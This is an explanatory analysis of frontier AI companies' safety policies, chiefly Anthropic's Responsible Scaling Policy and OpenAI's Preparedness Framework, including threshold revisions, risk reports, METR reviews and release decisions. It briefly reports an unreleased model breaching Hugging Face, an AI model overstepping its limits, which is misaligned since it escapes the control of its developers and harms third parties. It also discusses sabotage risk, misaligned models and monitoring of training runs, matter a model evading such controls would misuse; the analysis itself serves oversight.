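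A risk report is Anthropic's own assessment of the total risk from its models, published every three to six months. It must cover the models' abilities, their safeguards and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic concludes that risk across the industry is high, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must say how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. These duties preserve part of the old escape clause, because Anthropic must still give an uncomfortable public explanation if it goes ahead because its models add little risk.

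The reports have been more candid than some critics expected. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had doubted that the reports would be worth much, concedes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong, because the company disclosed a good deal of alarming information that it could have kept to itself. But the policy didn't require Anthropic to slow development or take any other action when the estimate rose, and Axios reports that the company was not slowing development broadly.

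Much therefore depends on whether outsiders can contest the company's assessment. METR reviewed the section of the February 2026 report on automated AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version. They did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic should invite this sort of criticism through its reports, but it can publish such a review and still proceed.

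Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had redacted it so heavily that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. Version 3.2 let the Trust request a review and approve the reviewers, although Mowshowitz notes that it didn't request one for the August report. In version 3.4 Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction, at least in general terms, but it stopped promising to show the full report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now has to show the report to at least 200 employees, so fewer people can notice if the public version leaves out something important. The company attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some material.

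### The AI research threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in version 2.0 and split it in two in version 2.1. A model that could fully automate entry-level research work would reach the lower level, called AI R&D-4. Anthropic would then have to write an affirmative case identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

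On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, the ability to automate the work of one junior employee. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later without that threshold. Its new threshold was the ability to automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of "large, top-tier teams" of researchers.

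Few changes in the policy's history came so close to the trigger. Anthropic didn't use the change to avoid the work. It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, without waiting for the model to cross the threshold, and version 3.0 gave sabotage its own category, which covers less capable systems. But while the policy used to require this work once a model reached a stated capability, Anthropic now says only that it expects to keep meeting the standard in this category and can't guarantee that it will.

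Anthropic then had to revise the new threshold repeatedly. Version 3.0's working definition was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer to either the overall pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the pace of progress. The two differ considerably, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for experiments and computing power. If developers triple both their computing power and their efficiency in using it in an ordinary year, they make a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

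Under version 3.4, models cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if the pace of progress doubles, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. The doubling is relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

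Because the pace of progress must beat both baselines, AI could more than double it without crossing the threshold. Suppose the fastest sustained pace without AI's help was 10 points a year on some index of ability. Computing power then becomes scarce, so the pace without AI would now be 5, but AI systems doing research raise it to 12. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed unless the pace reached 20 or the models could replace the whole research staff. It argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a pace of 12 might hold steady rather than accelerate. But AI systems would then be responsible for much of the company's progress and perhaps some of its safety analysis, and the safeguards at this threshold are partly meant to address that reliance.

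Anthropic says the threshold is difficult to define, and Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. Anthropic's models were improving as it made the revisions. Mowshowitz reports that a new internal model scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

Since version 3.0, a model has counted as "highly capable" only if it reaches the AI research threshold, and both of the remaining commitments to delay apply only to highly capable models. A higher threshold therefore postpones the point at which either commitment could require Anthropic to delay. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but fell short of the AI research threshold would not trigger either commitment.

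### The threshold for new weapons

Anthropic uses separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, and the wording of this threshold has stayed the same throughout version 3. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new weapons on 26 May 2026. Previously, a model crossed that threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors" to make and use weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Now the model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to making them.

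A well-resourced team would have to be able to complete the whole process with the model's help, from designing the agent to spreading it, without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This is a much more demanding test of the model's ability. A model that halved the team's time or corrected its worst mistakes would help significantly without replacing the specialist. Mowshowitz thinks that a model removing the need for scarce expertise is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic now considers only that one.

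Two other parts of the revision make the threshold easier to cross. It now covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the old wording required far worse consequences. Anthropic also compares the team with one that has access only to the best AI models of 2023, so the company can't argue that a new model adds little because last year's model was already nearly as dangerous.

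Anthropic announced the change in one sentence, saying that the new wording tracked the threat more closely. Its August risk report listed the revisions to both thresholds again. The changelog cites no trial or expert study in support. The wording alone doesn't show whether the change relaxed the policy overall, because that depends on which models fall between the two definitions.

### Karnofsky's account and the replies

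Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky reports "enormous" pressure inside the company to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He also describes a grey zone in which the company could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof.

Even so, Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, and he credits the policy with Anthropic's protections against jailbreaks. An approaching requirement gave people across the company a reason to build defences they might otherwise have put off. His admission of pressure deserves more weight than his reassurance, since an employee has little to gain from admitting pressure and an obvious interest in defending the company's decisions. The admission also matches Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.6, in which the company still ruled out a threshold but found it increasingly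 difficult to do so.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic employees had told others the policy was binding. If so, it matters less that the board was always entitled to amend it. People who joined the company, or defended it in public, may have relied on what employees told them and never read the amendment rule. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Anthropic replies in the policy that it always meant the document to evolve. This answers the charge that Anthropic broke its rules better than it answers the complaint that its employees led people to expect a binding commitment.

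*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. GovAI's researchers value the roadmap and the risk reports but note that both still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. They also worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their policies without offering anything comparable in return.

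Anthropic still cites the policy in its defence. When a departing researcher accused it of gambling with people's lives in September 2026, the company pointed to its testing and to the policy. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes the policy as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. That description fits version 2.2 better than version 3.4, which requires the company to slow down only in the two competitive situations.

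### Where practice departs from the text

Anthropic has sometimes done more than its policy required. It wrote sabotage reports before any threshold obliged it to, and in 2026 it delayed some work for safety reasons, though version 3 didn't require it to. Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed it if the model falls just short but is obviously dangerous. He thinks Anthropic's release decisions have been good so far, but he would still rather companies honoured a threshold even when doing so seems foolish, because they will always be able to find reasons for an exception.

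A company can also do less than its policy requires without changing the wording. From May 2025, Anthropic was supposed to protect the models that needed ASL-3 protection with classifiers, automatic filters that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' traffic until April 2026. In those eleven months, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of the policy with version 3.0 and repeated its commitment to maintain ASL-3 protections. Outsiders learned of the gap only when Anthropic disclosed it in the August risk report.

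## Policy texts compared: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, OpenAI's policy still contained one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches "critical", the highest danger level, until it has specified safeguards strong enough for that level. OpenAI first promised to limit development this way in 2023 but has since changed many of the terms attached to that promise.

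### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four levels of risk (low, medium, high and critical) in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to score each model with and without safeguards. The framework called pausing a "last resort" that might still be necessary, and it exempted work that made a model safer. The table compares this version with its successor.

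| Term | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the score with safeguards is medium or below | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a high-level model | Less exact |
| Further development | Only if the score with safeguards is high or below | Halt at the critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Similar |
| Timing of tests | Throughout training, including after each doubling of effective computing power | Before release, and during training if forecasts justify it | Weaker |
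| Outside checks | Independent audits of the scores | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | Weaker |
| Misaligned models | Evidence of alignment at the critical level | Safeguards for large-scale internal use from the high level in cybersecurity | Stricter |
| A rival's unsafe release | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on three conditions | Weaker |

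The new release rule is less exact, but the old one had a serious flaw. OpenAI had planned to repeat its capability tests once the safeguards were in place. A model that refused every test question would score low and appear safe, even if a determined user could quickly get past the refusals. OpenAI now assesses how well each safeguard works. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the remaining risk is small enough and advises the chief executive.

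OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the revision brings "stronger requirements". A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the new version clearer and welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

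OpenAI also moved the thresholds in both directions. In 2023, one way for a model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". The 2025 version required this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to reach, so the halt applies sooner. When OpenAI later designated its model Astra as critical, it cited the model's ability to exploit flaws in many well-protected systems, which might not have met the 2023 wording.

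For biological weapons, OpenAI's halt on development now applies at a higher level of capability. Under the 2023 text, a model was rated "critical" if it enabled anyone at all to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI removed that condition, so such a model is now rated only "high", and the company may continue developing it as long as it keeps the model secure and adds safeguards against misuse before release.

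The critical level for AI research also became harder to reach. The 2023 text gave the example of a model that could independently find and confirm a way to double computing efficiency. In 2025, OpenAI required either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks), sustained for several months. If "several months" means three, the company could build about three new generations before meeting the speed test, although it might recognise a superhuman agent sooner.

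OpenAI disclosed some of these relaxations. It said it no longer tracked persuasion because the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and it wrote in its change log that it was giving safety drills lower priority. But the log's list of key changes did not include the weaker promise on audits or the end of testing after each doubling of computing power.

### The rewrite of August 2026

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, but it did not update it in time. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have critical abilities in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to Astra and to another unreleased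 model's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical designation on 1 September, and the company was still working on the new text at the end of that month.

The delay mattered because the 2025 framework contained detailed security requirements for the high level but none for the critical level, so OpenAI had to work out what a critical model required when it already had such a model. In August it continued some of Astra's training under tighter controls and kept other work paused.

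The measures OpenAI announced that month were mostly stricter than the old text. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever it trains or tests its most capable models with tools, and estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, even because the evidence is ambiguous, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This costs much less than delaying a launch because it affects one activity rather than a whole product.

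OpenAI has also moved its gates earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration.

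By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before external release. These reviews cover more stages than the 2025 framework, which concentrated on release. OpenAI states no review result that would oblige it to stop, and says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions. Even so, OpenAI tightened its requirements in response to a real incident.

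It is less clear which of OpenAI's promises have legal force. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the new legal requirements, and explained that the separate Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). The company designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under the California law. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore carry no fine if OpenAI breaks it.

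### xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a fuller version that August. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the August version, as Stelling and colleagues record. In July, between the two, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack ability. A draft doesn't bind anyone, so xAI broke no commitment by removing them. But if it had adopted the draft unchanged, its newest model would have been over the limit on the day the policy took effect.

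The August version did contain one firm limit. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. This is more definite than the "may consider" wording common in other frameworks, but it still allows a model to lie up to half the time on the test. Honesty is also a poor substitute for a capability threshold, because a perfectly truthful model could still help someone make a weapon.

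In its framework, quoted by Gallagher, Google DeepMind promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". That should prevent the company from relying indefinitely on old tests, but it decides what is meaningful or material. The framework is the broadest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined, and the only one to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

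Meta's framework is strongest in describing how a disaster might happen. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works out what a model would need to be able to do to cause them. In one scenario, a model breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. This scenario gives testers something specific to look for, but it doesn't specify what Meta must do if they find it.

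### Two attempts to grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, adapted their 65 criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Two researchers scored each of the twelve frameworks on every criterion, and two others reviewed the scores. A framework scored zero on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 per cent on one the company met to the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than discretionary ones.

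The criteria are grouped into four areas, each counting for a quarter of the total, and carry different weights within each area. The table gives the scores for the four companies, with Anthropic for comparison. Its last row combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
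| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best existing practices combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The lowest overall score was 8 per cent, for Cohere. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, so low scores partly reflect how new the field is. The last row reflects worse on the companies, because a developer could score three times the median just by adopting commitments its competitors have already made. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions weakened commitments or made them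 less specific without a clear justification.

They caution that a weaker text need not mean weaker practice. A company may also publish promises that it doesn't keep. xAI, for instance, had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports them. The scores also don't measure quality, so a company can score well for defining a threshold that is far too high to be useful.

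SaferAI's study ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' research and other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The study is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can hold a company to than of how safely the company behaves. Small differences in its scores mean little, since the researchers scored each criterion in steps as wide as 25 points. They also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

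The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index judges companies more broadly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mainly public documents and news reports, along with a survey that five companies completed. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and failed.

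The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near a danger threshold, which they called "moving the goalposts". OpenAI weakened its commitment but did not eliminate it, because its 2025 framework kept the halt at the critical level. The panel was independent of the companies but not neutral about the danger, as its members included the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, who have serious concerns about advanced AI. The only company reply in the Axios report is from Mistral, which wasn't among the four. It objected that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights, even though their customers can add their own safety controls.

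### Standards tied to competitors

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with high or critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support that claim.

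Standards could fall a long way even under these demanding conditions. Suppose outside testers need 100 hours to defeat the filters on Northfield's models, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model whose filters last 10 hours. Northfield could weaken its filters until they last only 15 hours and still be more protective than the rival. It could argue that the overall risk had barely changed, because criminals would use the rival's model anyway. A third developer with the same clause could then do the same. If the rival improved its filters, the other two would have to improve theirs to stay ahead, but no company has to improve first.

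Limits on marginal risk can also fail because small additions accumulate. If existing models create a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and four companies each release a model that adds the half a percentage point their rules allow, the risk rises to 3 per cent without any company breaking its rule. A fixed limit of 2 per cent on the total would have stopped the third release. This example assumes that each model adds a separate danger. If an attacker needs only one model and can already get it, the later releases add much less.

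A clause like OpenAI's also has advantages. If a company will lower its safeguards under pressure anyway, requiring it to say so reduces the damage, because regulators and the public learn that a rival has released something dangerous. OpenAI must also confirm what the rival has done before lowering its safeguards, so it has to keep them if it can't find out. Under Anthropic's version 3, by contrast, the same uncertainty removes a duty to delay. Finally, a company might refuse to promise strong safeguards at all if it could never adjust them.

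But OpenAI may not need to use the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models, in its ordinary review of whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't apply the three conditions to that judgement. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a rival had already raised the baseline risk, without announcing an adjustment.

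Gallagher, whose Midas Project tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, argues that rules written by the companies themselves "will converge on the weakest rules". The record so far is more mixed. OpenAI's 2025 framework credits Meta as an influence on its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and notes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Companies can copy good practices as well as bad ones, but a reporting procedure is far less burdensome to copy than a promise to delay a product.

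Gallagher also argues that Anthropic's original policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. OpenAI has since proposed common rules, according to a Ukrainian news report, РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. If every leading developer had to meet the same requirements, a rival with weak safeguards could be punished for breaking the rules, and others would no longer have that rival's weak safeguards as a reason to lower their own.

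## Release records: how evaluation gates were applied to particular models

Someone has to decide how a framework applies when a particular model is ready for release. The main records of these decisions are system cards (or model cards), in which developers report a model's test results at release. Risk reports, outside reviews and journalism also document them.

### Missed steps, 2022 to 2025

The earliest well-known case involves GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve powerful models before either company released them to users. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without going to the board for approval. The public learned of the test about eighteen months later, only because Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the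 New York Times in June 2024. He said he had been told that the board did nothing to stop the wider release after it found out. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had.

At OpenAI, the complaint was that safety testing was given too little time. The company's 2023 framework required tests before release but set no minimum length for them. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months now sometimes had days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that it hadn't cut corners on GPT-4o, though the launch had been stressful, and that automation had since made its tests more efficient. Automation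 speeds up a fixed set of tests but is less help in finding abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new public releases. Google said that this release was experimental, that it had tested the model beforehand and that documentation would follow. But the public could already use the model, so calling it experimental affected what Google published more than who had access. The first card was short and didn't discuss Google's safety framework. In a fuller version at the end of April, a month after the release, Google reported that the model had reached none of the framework's critical levels but had passed an early-warning mark for help with cyberattacks.

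### Claude Opus 4 and the precautionary use of ASL-3

The gate for Claude Opus 4 worked much as its designers had intended. Under the May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that was far enough from every capability threshold for the existing ASL-2 safeguards to suffice. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic could deploy it only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place, and had to run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need stronger ones.

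In one of Anthropic's trials, people tried to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not confirmed this. On 22 May 2025, it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

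The decision depended on the burden of proof. The policy required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final judgement, to show that a model was safely below the threshold. If they had instead needed to show that Opus 4 was above it, the same trial results would have allowed Anthropic to release the model with weaker safeguards. The decision was also relatively easy, because Anthropic had the safeguards ready and didn't have to delay the launch. The case is good evidence that a capability threshold can get a company to build protections in time, but little evidence of whether Anthropic would have accepted a long delay.

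The release record for Opus 4 also looked better in 2025 than it does now. Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the release, and the required filters did not run on contractors' traffic for the next eleven months. After disclosing that gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The gate led to the right decision about which safeguards Opus 4 needed, but a release record could not show whether those safeguards were running everywhere.

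### Saturated tests and staff judgement

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Developers usually rule out a dangerous ability by pointing to a low score, so when a safety gate relies on a saturated test, they need another reason to think a new model lacks that ability.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. Anthropic therefore relied partly on a survey of 16 staff members when it found that the model had not crossed the lower research threshold. None of them thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools built around it.

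People who use a model all day notice failures that benchmarks miss, so their opinion is useful. But 16 people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, a result of zero would be compatible with as many as 17 per cent of all staff disagreeing. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when they had taken 19 per cent longer. Those tools were far weaker than today's, but the programmers misjudged their own speed, and better tools won't necessarily correct that.

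The people who made the final judgement also had a stake in the outcome. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* identifies Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, as a co-founder and the chief scientist of Anthropic. He therefore had a leading role both in the company's research and in deciding whether it had reached a dangerous level.

By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated too. The company kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports "noticeably less conviction" in that rating. Anthropic was by then developing other measures, including the R&D Automation Index, which rates each part of the company's AI research work from AL0, where AI has no role, to AL5, where AI does the work alone. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude had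 reached AL4 for 26 per cent of the work by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. It had not reached AL5 in any area.

Different measures can give very different impressions of the same laboratory. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures can be right. If half of a project is writing code and the other half is waiting for experiments, writing the code 12 times faster shortens the project by less than half. But a company that can choose its measure after seeing the results has a lot of room to decide whether a model has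 crossed a threshold.

### GPT-6 Astra at the critical level

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after publicly confirming that it was the company's first model to cross the critical threshold, its highest, in cybersecurity. The company limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the general version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Read strictly, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development only once Astra reached the critical level, so OpenAI acted early by stopping some work in August, when this was only a possibility. But it continued some of the training. If Astra had already reached the critical level, the framework allowed this only if the tighter controls on that training met its requirement for safeguards, which OpenAI had to specify before continuing.

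OpenAI's framework set no detailed security standard for critical models, so its text can't settle whether OpenAI met the condition. The company could meet it by writing a standard for a model it already had and then judging that the model met that standard. Its Safety Advisory Group advised on the safeguards, and the company's leadership made the final decision. Nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI broke its framework, but the framework gave outsiders very little to check the decision against.

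The restricted release is consistent with the rest of the text, which allows OpenAI to release a dangerous model if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The general version still has Astra's underlying abilities, so its safety depends on its refusals withstanding attempts to defeat them. OpenAI's threshold kept most customers from getting the model's most dangerous abilities, but it delayed the release much less than the word "halt" might suggest.

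### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside review is the main check on records that developers write about themselves, and METR's work with Anthropic is the most detailed example. It began with a 2025 pilot, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for further evidence, which led both sides to revise their documents several times (METR, 2025). Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

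For the first full risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, but the report was less open than this suggests. METR noted that the section on automated research relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic didn't have to redact this evidence because it was never in the report.

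METR then spent 11 weeks on a much deeper investigation, with access to interviews and to scores for unreleased models. It published the results on 5 November 2026, together with a review of the August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the AI research threshold, which Anthropic treats as an early warning.

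One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic told the public that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version of the report. Anthropic's statement was accurate, but it would also have been accurate if the figure had been 1.2, so readers could not tell how close the company was to the threshold. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

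METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because 2 is well inside that range, a company would fail if it had to rule out a doubling before continuing, but pass if it had to act only on proof of one. METR's earlier rate is also not exactly the baseline in Anthropic's policy, which adds uncertainty.

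On the threshold's remaining conditions, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of the speedup to AI. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the investigation and the policy's wording that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check the evidence on whether the acceleration will continue, which is one of the policy's criteria.

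Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's review. METR could disclose that it had done so, and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In his full reply, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing methods for faster progress would increase the risk METR was assessing. But the right to redact also lets Anthropic decide how much of the evidence against its own judgement the public can see.

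System cards also describe models that a company releases, so they can miss evidence from unreleased ones. METR's evidence included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's cards did report a speed-up, but a smaller one. According to Mowshowitz, the reported factor was at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model, and the estimate rose to about 1.9 when the recent internal models were included. The cards also wouldn't reveal a test that staff ran but didn't report, or a model that managers decided not to test.

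### The AI research threshold in autumn 2026

The clearest news about this threshold came from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus for its public share sale. In the first version, dated 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until after the fact. On 2 November it amended the document to admit that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold.

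On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one model. It wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it reported in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner, who compared the filings, also found that Anthropic had removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

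Both statements can be true. Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, and the policy allows it to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This is sensible, because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waited for them would act too late. But a forecast is harder to check than a score, and Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

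Anthropic disclosed the determination in an amendment to its prospectus. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The amendment also set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which would value Anthropic at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong legal reason to mention the threshold there.

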